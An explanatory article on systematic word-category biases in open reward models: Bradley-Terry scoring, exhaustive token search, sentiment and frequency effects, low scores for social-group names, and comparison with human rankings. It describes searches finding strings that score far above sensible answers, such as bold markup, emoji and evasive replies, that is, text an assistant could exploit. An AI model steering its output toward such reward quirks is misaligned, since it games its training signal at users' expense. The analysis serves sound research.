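# Systematic biases of reward models across categories of words

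## How a reward model comes to score words

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would prefer that answer. AI developers use these numbers to train assistants such as ChatGPT. Since the network will score any text, even a single word, researchers can check which words score high or low. They have found patterns across whole categories of words, including words about affection, achievement, nature, sex and social groups, expressions of doubt, and jargon. Scores also vary with how common a word is. Some of these patterns may match what people prefer, but others clearly don't. The mismatches matter because training pushes an assistant towards whatever scores well.

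### From a rater's choice to an assistant

Developers usually train an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can answer users' questions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model trained in this last step is the assistant, which papers call the policy.

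To produce preference data, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, following guidelines written by the developer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that one choice often combines several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A record of the choice alone omits the reason for it, so a rater who rejects an answer for being insulting leaves the same mark as one who rejects it for being wrong.

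A reward model's score for a word such as "love" or "perhaps" comes from choices between whole answers, or from the language model it was built from, since nobody rates individual words during training. Developers usually start with a base model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and continue training on preference data. The reward model retains much of what the base model learned from its original training text.

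RLHF is now only one part of an assistant's later training. Lambert lists it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Word choice is part of style, which Lambert says is most of what preference training adds, along with "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

### The Bradley-Terry formula

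To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A to some prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

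Here is a real case. A developer who publishes as Ray2333 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face built a small reward model from Gemma 2 2B, using a collection of preference data called Skywork. Christian and Kirk's team gave it the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. According to the table in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, "LOVE" came first with 4.594, and "miracle" came 22nd with 3.859. The gap is 0.735, and sigmoid(0.735) is about 0.68. So the formula predicts that "LOVE" would beat "miracle" in about 68% of choices. (This assumes that the model's output sits on the Bradley-Terry scale. Ray2333, in *GRM Gemma 2B sftreg*, describes an older model of the same series as a Bradley-Terry model, so the assumption is reasonable.)

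The 68% is a forecast about raters. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, which makes nearly 33 billion possible pairs, but the Skywork collection has only about 77,000 preferences. Almost every one-word score is therefore an extrapolation from choices about other text.

Training sets the scores by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the formula predicted the raters' choices:

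loss = average over all pairs of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for reward models that learn from paired choices. If a rater compared the two words above, the loss on that pair would be 0.39 for picking "LOVE" and 1.13 for picking "miracle". Each choice also changes the gap between the two scores, with a push equal to the probability that the formula had given to the other outcome. A vote for "LOVE" widens the gap with a push of 0.32, and a vote for "miracle" narrows it with a push of 0.68. If "LOVE" gets 68 votes and "miracle" gets 32, the pushes cancel (68 × 0.32 = 32 × 0.68) and the gap stays the same. In general, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, training moves the predicted win rates towards the win rates in the data. A reward model therefore reflects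 the preferences of the particular people who made the choices, on the answers they saw.

The formula also rests on assumptions about those people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number per answer determines those preferences, only the difference between two answers' numbers matters, and each choice is independent of the other choices and of who the rater was. People often violate these assumptions.

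Raters' combined preferences can form a cycle. For example, two thirds of raters might put "love" above "freedom", two thirds "freedom" above "truth", and two thirds "truth" above "love". This can happen even when each rater is consistent, as long as different raters rank the words differently. No three scores can reproduce this pattern, a limitation that *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tries to remove. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives all three words the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the scores can't distinguish disagreement between groups of raters from indifference.

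### Tokens, categories and lexicons

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, such as a word, part of a word, or a symbol. Vocabularies also include code fragments, emoji, runs of blank space and words in many languages. Tokens don't correspond one to one with words. Rarer words may have no token of their own, while "LOVE", "Love" and "love" are different tokens, each with a second version that starts with a space. This is how variants of this one word fill six of the first seven places in the Gemma-based model's list.

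To score a category of words, researchers need a list of the words in it. They mostly borrow these lists, called lexicons, from psychology, where human experts have coded words for some property. Two lexicons cover sentiment: Bing sorts words into positive and negative, and AFINN-111 grades them from −5 to 5. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses two others for values. The "Big Two" lexicon separates agency words, for individual goals and ability (freedom, success), from communion words, for bonds with others (love, family). The second Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The team scores each category by the median rank of its listed words.

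Expert-coded word lists work well enough for broad comparisons, but an expert coded each word once, out of context, while a reward model scores it as the answer to a particular prompt, so its score depends on the prompt. "Love" should score well as the greatest thing ever and badly as the worst, so the 2026 study used 54 prompts, half of them positive and half negative. Methods that need each word to be a single token also cover fewer words. For one analysis, the same team could use only the 82 Big Two nouns that appear in both Gemma's and Llama's vocabularies.

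### Why researchers compare ranks

The formula doesn't justify comparing one reward model's score for a word with another's, because it uses only the differences between scores within a model. Adding 100 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so the zero point ends up wherever training happens to leave it. Across the ten reward models in the 2025 study, the mean score on the "greatest thing ever" prompt, taken over the tokens that all ten share, ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, so a score of 0 would be far above average in the lowest-scoring model and well below average in the highest-scoring one.

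Scores from different models cannot safely be compared even after subtracting each model's mean, because their spread also differs. The variance was about 12 in one model and below 0.001 in another. Taken literally, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a word one standard deviation ahead of another would win about 97% of the time under the first model and about 51% under the second. The more likely explanation is that some developers' models do not put their scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, though the gap could reflect a real difference in how much raters agreed.

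Ranks avoid both problems. In the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scores 4.594 and ranks first. In a Llama-based model from the same developer, it scores 3.250 and ranks fourth, behind three spellings of "freedom". These ranks can be compared, unlike the scores, but the two vocabularies differ in size (Llama 3's has about 128,000 tokens, half of Gemma's), so a fair comparison also needs a list of words that both models can score.

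Ranks don't show how far apart scores are. "LOVE" and "miracle" are 21 places and 0.735 points apart at the top of the list, where scores are sparse. In the middle, where scores are crowded together, a gap of 0.735 points probably spans thousands of tokens, so a large difference in rank can reflect a tiny difference in score.

### What training does with the scores

If developers simply trained an assistant to get the highest score it could, it would tend to drift into odd text that happens to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write p0(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and p(y) for the assistant's. Training looks for the p that maximises

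average of r(y) − β × KL(p, p0).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y)/p0(y)) over the assistant's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The best possible assistant has a simple form:

p(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β), and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, we define q(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/p0(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(p, q). The first term is fixed, and the second is largest when p equals q, so the objective is highest there.

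Here β always means the strength of the penalty, so a large β holds the assistant close to its starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses β in this way, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) has the same formula with τ in place of β. In the 2026 paper by Christian and colleagues, β is the inverse of the penalty's strength. The solution contains exp(β × r) and the penalty is multiplied by 1/β, so a large β means a weak penalty.

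The arbitrary zero point has no effect at this stage, because a constant added to every score for a prompt goes into Z and cancels. The result depends only on the gaps between scores, the starting probabilities and β. If the starting model gave "LOVE" and "miracle" equal chances, then at β = 1 the assistant would produce "LOVE" about 2.1 times as often (68 to 32), the same odds that the formula predicts for raters. At a smaller β, the assistant's odds would be more lopsided than the raters'. If "miracle" had started out ten times as likely, it would still lead at β = 1, by nearly five to one. These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

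### What "bias" can mean

The prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, and "love" is a good answer, so its high score is not in itself a bias. Calling a score biased requires a standard for what the score should have been, and studies in this field take that standard from three different sources.

The most direct standard is people's own rankings or choices over the same items, which researchers collect and compare with the reward model's scores. The 2025 study did this with votes from a website where visitors pick which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. Only such a comparison can show that a reward model departs from what people prefer, and the finding is limited to the people who voted and the question they answered.

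Showing that a reward model is biased also takes more than a single example. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model scores two answers about why leaves change colour. The long answer, full of bold type, contains an invented hormone and gets −3.0312. The short, correct answer gets −3.0468. Skilled raters would surely choose the short one, as the paper argues, but under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap this small means the two answers are almost equally likely to be preferred. The paper's test on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with the better answer marked, is better evidence. The same reward model chose the marked answer 95% of the time when it was the longer of the two and 78% of the time when it was the shorter, so its mistakes tended to favour the longer answer.

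Other studies take an answer, add "I am not sure, but" or change the name of a social group, and score both versions. Since nothing else differs, any change in score must come from the change in wording. This doesn't show whether people would have reacted the same way. Raters may well mark down a hedge too, and for some questions they'd be right. With social groups, the argument usually rests on fairness instead. Many would say that two sentences differing only in the group they name deserve the same score, whatever raters think. On that view, a gap is a fault even where the reward model reproduces its raters' judgments accurately.

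A third approach compares reward models with each other. The 2026 study compares models built on Llama with models built on Gemma, and its own training experiments change the base model while holding the preference data fixed. Any difference that remains in those experiments must come from the base model, because the raters' choices were the same. If two such models rank "freedom" and "love" in opposite orders, at least one of them must disagree with any given group's ranking, but the comparison doesn't show which.

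## Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A vocabulary is finite, so researchers can score every one-token answer to a question instead of guessing which words to try. Christian and Kirk's team did this for ten open reward models in 2025. In the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues call the method exhaustive token search.

### How the search works

Christian and colleagues wrote the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" as a user's message, in the chat format of each reward model. They then recorded the model's score for each token in the vocabulary as the assistant's whole reply, and sorted the scores. Because the list includes every token, its top and bottom are certain to be the best and worst one-token answers for that prompt and model. The researchers point out that the search needs no sampling, so the result doesn't depend on settings such as temperature, which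 controls how random a language model's output is.

Four of the ten models started from Gemma and six from Llama. They had between 2 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and all did well on the RewardBench test.

Scoring every possible answer gives certainty, but it is practical only when answers are very short. A machine that scores 1,000 answers a second would finish Gemma's 256,000 one-token answers in a little over four minutes, but would need two years for the about 65 billion two-token answers.

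### Two lists from one developer

According to Christian and colleagues, Ray2333's Gemma-based model and the 3-billion-parameter Llama-based one were trained on the same preference data. Their lists still begin with different words.

Besides spellings of "love", the top of the Gemma-based list includes "felicity", "wonder", "hope", "bliss" and "joy". It also includes "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passing stranger has a life as complex as one's own. A researcher would be unlikely to include that word in a hand-picked list. "Miraculous" ranks above "miracle", although the question asks for a thing, which calls for a noun. The top 22 words in the Llama-based list include "freedom", "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience". Christian and Kirk's team see the Llama-based list as a more individualistic and active picture of what people value,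 and the Gemma-based list as more emotional and more concerned with other people.

The two models rank "freedom" and "LOVE" in opposite orders, but they disagree much less starkly than the rankings alone suggest. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scores 3.359 and "LOVE" scores 3.250, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that "freedom" would win about 53% of choices between them, nearly a tie. In the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scores 4.594, while "freedom" isn't among the first 22 tokens and so scores no more than 3.859. The formula therefore predicts that "LOVE" would win at least 68% of the time.

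The pair isn't typical of the ten models either. Some spelling of "love" ranks first in all of them except this Llama-based model and another from Skywork, where "LIFE" ranks first. In Ray2333's larger Llama-based model, with 8 billion parameters, "LOVE" ranks first and the marker that ends a text ranks second. The top 20 tokens also include three programming terms but no form of "freedom". These lists alone therefore aren't enough to establish the contrast between love and freedom, which the 2026 study tested with many more words and prompts.

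The two models differ more in their lowest-scoring tokens than in their highest-scoring ones. The lowest 22 in the Gemma-based model include words for murder and sexual violence, two spellings of "Hitler", profanity, and slurs against Black, gay and disabled people. They also include "ransomware" and, oddly, "pathologist". None of them is computer code, whereas 18 of the lowest 22 in the Llama-based model are, including ".assertFalse", which has the lowest score, about −11.4. The other four are a word for sexual violence, "jihadists", "homosexual" and "homosexuals".

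Christian and Kirk's team suggest that the Gemma-based list reflects training for harmlessness, because its lowest tokens concern harm, and that the Llama-based list reflects more of the training for helpfulness, because its lowest tokens include stray code, which is useless as an answer. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the follow-up, which reports that both models were trained on the same preference data. If so, a difference in what raters wanted can't explain why the lowest tokens on the two lists differ so much.

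Part of the difference comes from the vocabularies. Llama's vocabulary contains code tokens that Gemma's lacks, so those tokens can appear only in the Llama-based model's ranking. A ranking of shared tokens in the 2026 study has 85,517 entries, so roughly a third of Llama's tokens have no counterpart in Gemma. When the 2025 team kept only the shared tokens, 8 of the Llama-based model's 20 lowest-scoring tokens were code or punctuation. Most of the rest were words, including "murderers", "shootings", "coronavirus" and "lesbians". The Gemma-based model still had no code in its lowest 20, so some of the difference remains.

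Names for social groups appear at the bottom of both full lists. The Gemma-based model gives −9.250 to a plural noun for Black people, and the Llama-based model ranks "homosexuals" second from last, at about −11.3. Most of the vocabulary would be an odder answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" than the name of a group, yet "homosexuals" scores below thousands of meaningless fragments. The team suspects that such words appear too often in answers that raters rejected.

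The lowest-scoring words differ between models. In one Llama-based model, the lowest 20 include ordinary Persian and Arabic words, such as those for oil, skin, September and Iraq. A Persian answer to an English question is a poor answer whatever it means, so these scores are probably weak evidence of a bias against oil or September. In another, the lowest 20 include both "Democrats" and "Republicans". In one Gemma-based model, they include "airlines", "semesters" and "glanced", for which nobody has offered a good explanation.

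The team compared whole lists using Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Tau was positive for every pair of models but varied widely. Models close together on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to rank tokens alike, and base model explained some further variation. Ten models make only 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them, so the comparison can't separate the causes of this variation with much precision.

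### A few high scores and many low ones

In all ten models the scores have a positive skew: most tokens score low, and a few score far above the rest. The usual measure is

skewness = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)³.

Cubing each score's difference from the mean keeps its sign and gives the largest differences the most weight, so the result is positive when the scores furthest from the mean are mostly above it. Across the ten models, the result ranged from 0.07, which indicates a nearly symmetrical distribution, to 1.76.

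In Ray2333's Gemma-based model, for example, the skewness is 1.46. The mean over shared tokens is about −5.3 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. "LOVE" is about seven standard deviations above the mean, while the lowest token is only about three below. The model's scores differ much more among good answers than among bad ones.

A perfectly accurate reward model might well show the same pattern, because very few of the 256,000 tokens are sensible answers to the question, and there may be no good reason to score one piece of stray code above another. The team also notes that a positive skew may suit the reward model's purpose. Training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers, so the differences among those answers matter most.

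It becomes a problem if the model also scores harmless nonsense and harmful answers too similarly. The skewness figure can't show whether this happens, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of low-scoring tokens.

### Positive words, negative words and the worst thing ever

To find out what influenced the scores, the team looked up tokens in two sentiment lexicons, Bing and AFINN-111. Positive words scored higher than negative ones in both, as they should when the question asks for the greatest thing ever.

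The team then fitted separate lines to the positive and the negative words. The slope gives the average change in score for one step on AFINN's scale. In eight of ten models, the slope was steeper for positive words, meaning that the score changed more between a mildly good word and a very good one than between a mildly bad word and a very bad one. The difference in slopes across all ten models was statistically significant (t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05).

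Unequal steps in AFINN's scale can't fully explain the steeper slope for positive words, because the pattern depends on the question. People may see a wider gap between 2 and 3 than between −3 and −2, but that difference would not reverse when the question changed and the words stayed the same. When the team asked "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?", the scores hardly changed, and nine of ten models had the steeper slope for positive words. With "the worst thing ever", negative words scored higher and, on average, had the steeper slope.

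The result for "worst" is weaker than the average suggests, since only five of ten models showed it. The reward models clearly give higher scores to words that fit the question. It is less clear whether they also spread out the scores of fitting words more when the question is negative.

Christian and Kirk's team compare this with human behaviour. In experiments they cite, people choosing between two holidays tended to pick the one with more good points and more bad points, both when asked which they preferred and when asked which to cancel. People pay more attention to the good points when the question is positive and to the bad points when it is negative.

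The team therefore suggests that asking raters which answer is worse might help. Developers usually ask which answer is better, and this may leave the reward model insensitive to differences among bad answers. The two questions are equivalent in the Bradley-Terry formula, because the probability that A is better equals the probability that B is worse. So the suggestion works only if raters answer the two questions inconsistently, as the people choosing holidays did. The team did not test the suggestion by training a reward model on "which is worse" choices.

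Many tokens score badly on both the prompt for "best" and the prompt for "worst", some score well on only one, and a few score well on both. The scores on one prompt are therefore not simply the reverse of the scores on the other.

The last group is mostly evasive answers, such as "depends", "subjective", "impossible" and "disputed", which rank near the top in several models when the team adds the two scores. These are defensible replies to either question, and someone who dislikes being asked to name the best thing ever may prefer them. Other cases look like noise, which is expected when scores extrapolate from very different text. For example, "Belgium" and "Denise" are among the 20 tokens with the highest totals in Ray2333's 8-billion-parameter model.

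Code, profanity, slurs and names of groups are at the low end. In the Gemma-based model from Ray2333, 14 of the 20 tokens with the lowest totals are names for ethnic, national, religious or sexual groups. "Jews" has the lowest total. The list also includes "Germans" and "Whites", so the low scores aren't confined to minorities.

A reward model should give "Jews" a very low score as an answer to a question about the worst thing ever, since any decent rater would reject it. If the model has learned to mark down one-word answers that name a group, whatever the question, its low scores are appropriate when the question is negative. But the same rule also puts group names below random symbols when the question is positive, which shouldn't happen if the model scores answers by how well they fit the question. The team calls the result linguistic erasure, meaning that assistants trained on such scores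 might avoid mentioning these groups. One-word answers can't show whether the low scores carry over to ordinary sentences about those groups.

Subtracting the "worst" score from the "best" score gives a more sensible ranking. Love, joy and happiness lead in most models, while war, abuse and cancer come last. (In Ray2333's 8-billion-parameter model the leader is "pizza", and bacon, tacos and kittens also make the top 20.)

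### Do common words score higher?

Christian and Kirk's team also report a frequency bias, in which common words get higher scores than rare ones, regardless of meaning. They took word counts from a published frequency list for written and spoken English, based on the British National Corpus, and fitted a line predicting each token's score from the logarithm of its word's frequency. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from one use per million words to ten counts as much as an increase from ten to a hundred.

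The slope was positive and statistically significant for most models on every prompt. But positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and they also score higher when the question is positive. The team therefore fitted a second model that included sentiment:

score = a + b × log(frequency) + c × sentiment.

Here b is the effect of frequency among words of equal sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models had a positive frequency slope with p < 0.05.

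| Prompt | Frequency alone | With sentiment included |
|---|---|---|
| "best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

The team concludes that including sentiment did not eliminate the effect and made it stronger for the negative prompt. This is correct but incomplete. The drop from ten models to two is at least as important, because it means most of the evidence for "best" disappears when sentiment is included.

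The counts move in opposite directions because leaving sentiment out of the equation changes the fitted frequency slope from b to b + c × d, where d measures how much more positive common words are than rare ones. In English d is above zero. The first analysis therefore exaggerates the effect of frequency on a positive prompt, where c is above zero, and understates it on the negative prompt, where c is below zero. The second column is more reliable, and it gives decent support for a frequency bias on "worst", mixed support on "greatest" and very little on "best".

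Even the counts in the second column are unreliable. "Best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same thing, and the scores for the two prompts correlate strongly in every model, yet the count is two for one and five for the other. Several slopes are probably so close to the significance threshold that small changes push them across it. Counting significant results also hides the size of the effect, which matters more than whether p falls just above or below 0.05. And if the second analysis left out words that have no sentiment rating, part of the drop could come from the smaller sample, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

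The team thinks the effect, if real, is probably a bias, because a reward model should measure qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which have nothing to do with how often a word occurs. A base model learns to predict text, so it gives common words higher probabilities. The team suspects that this knowledge of word frequencies carries over to the reward model.

Any leak from the base model to the reward model is limited, and it isn't a simple reward for common words. The team also listed the most probable first tokens of replies from Google's Gemma models. For several of the base models, these included "The", "I" and "Well", which are common because many sentences start with them. None of those three words is in the top 20 of any of the ten reward models.

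Another possibility is that people like common words. People tend to like things more the more often they encounter them, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, and this may influence raters too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that human preference data favour familiar text, a pattern known as typicality bias. If raters share this bias, a reward model that scores common words higher would accurately reflect their preferences. Common words may also be better answers here. Asked for the worst thing ever in one word, most people would say "war" or "death", and few would say "perfidy". Controlling for sentiment can't remove this difference, because being rare doesn't make "perfidy" less negative.

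A related finding comes from research on language models as judges, where a researcher asks an ordinary language model to pick the better of two answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined why judges tend to favour answers from models in their own family, such as those from the same developer. These answers were more predictable to the judges, which on average gave each token about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other models' answers. Adding predictability to the statistical model shrank the estimated family effect by 61%, and more predictable answers won more support even after accounting for family (coefficient 0.144). The paper leaves open whether predictability causes the preference. It also measured whole answers, where context can make a rare word highly predictable (for example, "cell" is easy to predict after "the mitochondria is the powerhouse of the"). The finding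 therefore makes a familiarity effect in reward models more plausible but does not test it.

Predictable text isn't always worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes that the quality of generated text falls when the text is either too probable or too improbable. A slight preference for common words could improve answers that would otherwise be strange.

A frequency bias would matter more in training than a small slope suggests, because the starting model already gives common words higher probabilities. If the reward contains b × log(frequency), using natural logarithms, then the factor exp(r/β) in the formula for the best possible assistant contains frequency^(b/β). With b/β = 0.1, a word ten times as common as another would gain a further factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26. This factor grows as β shrinks. Christian and Kirk's team suggest that this might contribute to the generic prose chatbots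 are known for, but they didn't train an assistant to test this.

### Longer answers

There are too many possible long answers to score them all, so the team used a search guided by the reward model's gradient, which estimates how the score would change if one token replaced another. The search starts from a string of filler, tries the most promising replacements, keeps an improvement and repeats, without changing the string's length. It finds answers with very high or very low scores, but the result depends on the starting text, and unlike the exhaustive search, it can't guarantee that no other answer has a more extreme score.

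On Ray2333's Gemma-based model, the best short answer for "the greatest thing ever" was "LIFE." preceded by two asterisks, which open bold type in Markdown. It scored 9.445, while the best single token, "LOVE", scored 4.594. Since "LIFE" alone must score below "LOVE", the asterisks and full stop added at least 4.85 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers means the formatted "LIFE." would beat "LOVE" more than 99% of the time. Raters seem unlikely to care that much about an unclosed formatting mark.

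Formatting can therefore change a score more than differences in meaning do among the top-ranked single words. This is probably because the preference data consist mostly of complete, formatted answers, so a bare word resembles an unfinished answer whatever it means.

For longer answers, the team removed "in one word" from the question. The highest-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" reached 9.680. It was ungrammatical, praised "authentic Love" in bold and ended with "Cheers friend!" Another answer scored nearly as high with a garbled statement that there is no best thing and that it's all subjective. Such statements scored well for both questions, especially for "worst". One of the highest-scoring answers to the "worst" question described itself as a famous response that "WINS!" Emoji were also common in high-scoring answers.

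Low-scoring answers were largely code fragments run together, and the lowest scored below −16. The word "Jews" appeared in short low-scoring answers for both "greatest" and "worst", as it had in the one-word rankings.

Christian and colleagues regard these results as preliminary evidence that one-word findings extend to longer text. Love, evasive answers, code and group names all score as one would expect from the one-word lists. But the evidence comes from a handful of searches on one model, and searching for extreme scores will turn up strange text. An assistant that stays close to its starting model would almost never write most of these strings. The team didn't test the sentiment or frequency results on longer answers, so those still apply only to single tokens.

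### Which questions and which models

These findings were first based on three English questions with very similar wording. Christian and colleagues later found consistent results for value words with their 54 prompts. That makes it less likely that the wording of one question produced those patterns, but every prompt still invited a very short answer about what is good or bad, which few people ask an assistant for. In ordinary use a word appears inside a sentence, and a reward model that gives "sex" a low score as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is may not penalize it in an answer about biology.

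The sample of ten is also limited to models that anyone could download. It includes none of the reward models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to train their own chatbots. Those companies keep their reward models private and may train them on far more data, with different guidelines for raters. Even for the open models, the training data is often too poorly documented to trace a strange score to its source.

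## Comparing reward models' rankings with people's

Reward models score "love" high and the names of social groups low. To find out whether people would do the same, Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with votes on a website called EloEverything.

### How the website ranks things

The site takes its items from Wikipedia and shows them in pairs, with pictures, such as "Bike lane" against "Sliced bread". The question is "Which do you rank higher?", and visitors can pick one, ask for more context or skip the pair. In January 2025 the team collected the whole record of 1,805,124 choices by 12,515 users, or about 144 each. The paper gives the number of items as both 7,530 and 7,350. The first is almost certainly right, because every choice involves two items, so 7,530 items would average 479.4 choices each, the average the paper reports, while 7,350 would average 491.

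To turn choices into a ranking, the site uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. Each item has a rating R, and in the usual chess version

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. After each vote, the winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where P is the chance of winning that the formula gave the winner before the vote and K is a constant that sets the step size. The formula and the updates are the same as in Bradley-Terry training, except for the scale. Dividing a chess rating by about 174 gives a Bradley-Terry score. The website and a reward model therefore make the same kind of estimate, but from different people's choices about different things.

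A rating takes many votes to stabilize. "Evolution" had 3,195 votes, but the rapper Mac Miller had six, and after six votes a rating still mostly reflects its starting value. Items with so few votes add noise to the human ranking, which lowers its agreement with any other ranking.

The team couldn't reuse its search over single tokens because the items average 2.1 words. Instead, it gave the same ten reward models the prompt "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?", had them score each item as the answer, and converted the scores to ranks.

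### How often models and people agree

Kendall's tau between a model's ranking and the human one averaged 0.29, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Between two models it averaged 0.55. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If we ignore ties, the two shares add up to 1, so

share in the same order = (1 + tau) / 2.

A reward model and the website's users would agree on about 65% of pairs, and two reward models would agree on about 78%, compared with 50% by chance.

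The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because all ten models answered the same question about the same text, and their rankings don't contain the noise that comes from items with few votes. It would be better to compare the 65% with the agreement between two separate groups of voters. If two halves of the users agreed on only 75% of pairs, then 65% would be fairly good. The team had no data on individual users, so that figure is unknown.

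The models agreed less with people about the order of things people dislike. Tau was 0.19 within the 100 items people ranked highest (about 60% of pairs in the same order) and 0.08 within the lowest 100 (54%). Both are below the 0.29 for the full ranking partly because items ranked close together are harder to order, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. For example, people ranked "The Holocaust" last, while most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

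This matches the skewed scores in the one-word lists. The same caution applies, because a question about the greatest thing ever gives no reason to rank one terrible answer above another, whereas the website's visitors had to choose one.

The models' highest-ranked items were mostly feelings and states of mind, such as "Unconditional love", "Imagination", "Hope" and "Happiness". "Unconditional love" came first in five models and "Compassion" in another. Two first-place items are harder to explain. Ray2333's 8-billion-parameter model ranked "Sports bra" first, and a model from the developer RLHFlow ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics, first.

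### Nature, technology, sex and social groups

Christian and colleagues report that, relative to the website's users, models undervalue nature, technology, sexual content and the item "Black people". The table gives their examples, with rank 1 as the best. The last column, which isn't from the paper, is a rough estimate of where a typical model would rank the item based only on the moderate overall agreement of 0.29.

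| Category | Item | People's rank | Mean model rank | Expected from overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Universe | 1 | 320 | 400 |
| Nature | Gravity | 7 | 320 | 600 |
| Nature | Breathing | 16.5 | 321 | 800 |
| Technology | Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 | 1,000 |
| Technology | Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 | 1,200 |
| Technology | Electronics | 78 | 3,966 | 1,200 |
| Sex | Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 | 1,100 |
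| Sex | Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 | 1,000 |
| Social groups | Black people | about 203 | 6,591 | 1,500 |

An estimate like this is necessary because an item that people rank first can only stay first or fall in another ranking. The estimate assumes that people's ratings and a model's scores follow a joint normal distribution, in which case a tau of 0.29 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of sin(π × 0.29 / 2), or 0.44. "Universe", the top item of 7,530 in the human ranking, sits about 3.65 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying by 0.44 puts it 1.6 standard deviations above the average in the model's ranking. About 5% of items lie above that point, so "Universe" would rank roughly 400th.

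On this estimate, the models ranked all three nature examples better than their overall agreement with people would predict, and 320th out of 7,530 is still in the top 5%. These examples are therefore no evidence of a bias against nature, though one might appear if someone sorted all the items into categories and compared the averages. The technology results are mixed, with only "Electronics" falling far below its expected place.

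The gaps for sex and for "Black people" are much larger than the estimate allows. One or two unusual models also can't account for the mean rank of 5,913 for "Human sexual activity". If five of the ten models had ranked it in the top half, the mean could be no higher than about 5,650, so at least six ranked it in the bottom half. By the same arithmetic, at least eight ranked "Black people" in the bottom half.

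Some caution is still needed, because the team was looking for the largest differences, and among 7,530 items a few will land far from their expected place by chance. But names of social groups also filled the bottom of the one-word lists, which strengthens the case for a pattern.

### What the comparison itself could explain

The website's users are self-selected and have no reason to answer truthfully. People who enjoy ranking Wikipedia articles may like science and computers more than most people do, which would help explain why they ranked "Gravity", "Technology" and "Electronics" so highly. Self-selection might also explain some of their preference for sex. It's a poor explanation for the result on "Black people". The general public might rank the item lower than the users did, at 203, but it's hard to believe that a representative sample would put it below seven eighths of the list,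 as the models did.

Only the people saw pictures. A photograph of a galaxy might win votes for "Universe", and a picture can make clear what an unfamiliar title means. But pictures can't explain why the models ranked "Sex" and "Human sexual activity" almost 3,900 places apart. The two titles mean nearly the same thing, and people ranked them 24.5 places apart. One possible reason is that "Human sexual activity" is the title of an encyclopedia article and sounds like one, and nobody would give it as an answer to "What is the greatest ever?" Part of the gap may therefore come from the stiff phrasing, so "Sex", at about twice its expected rank, is probably the fairer measure of how models treat the subject.

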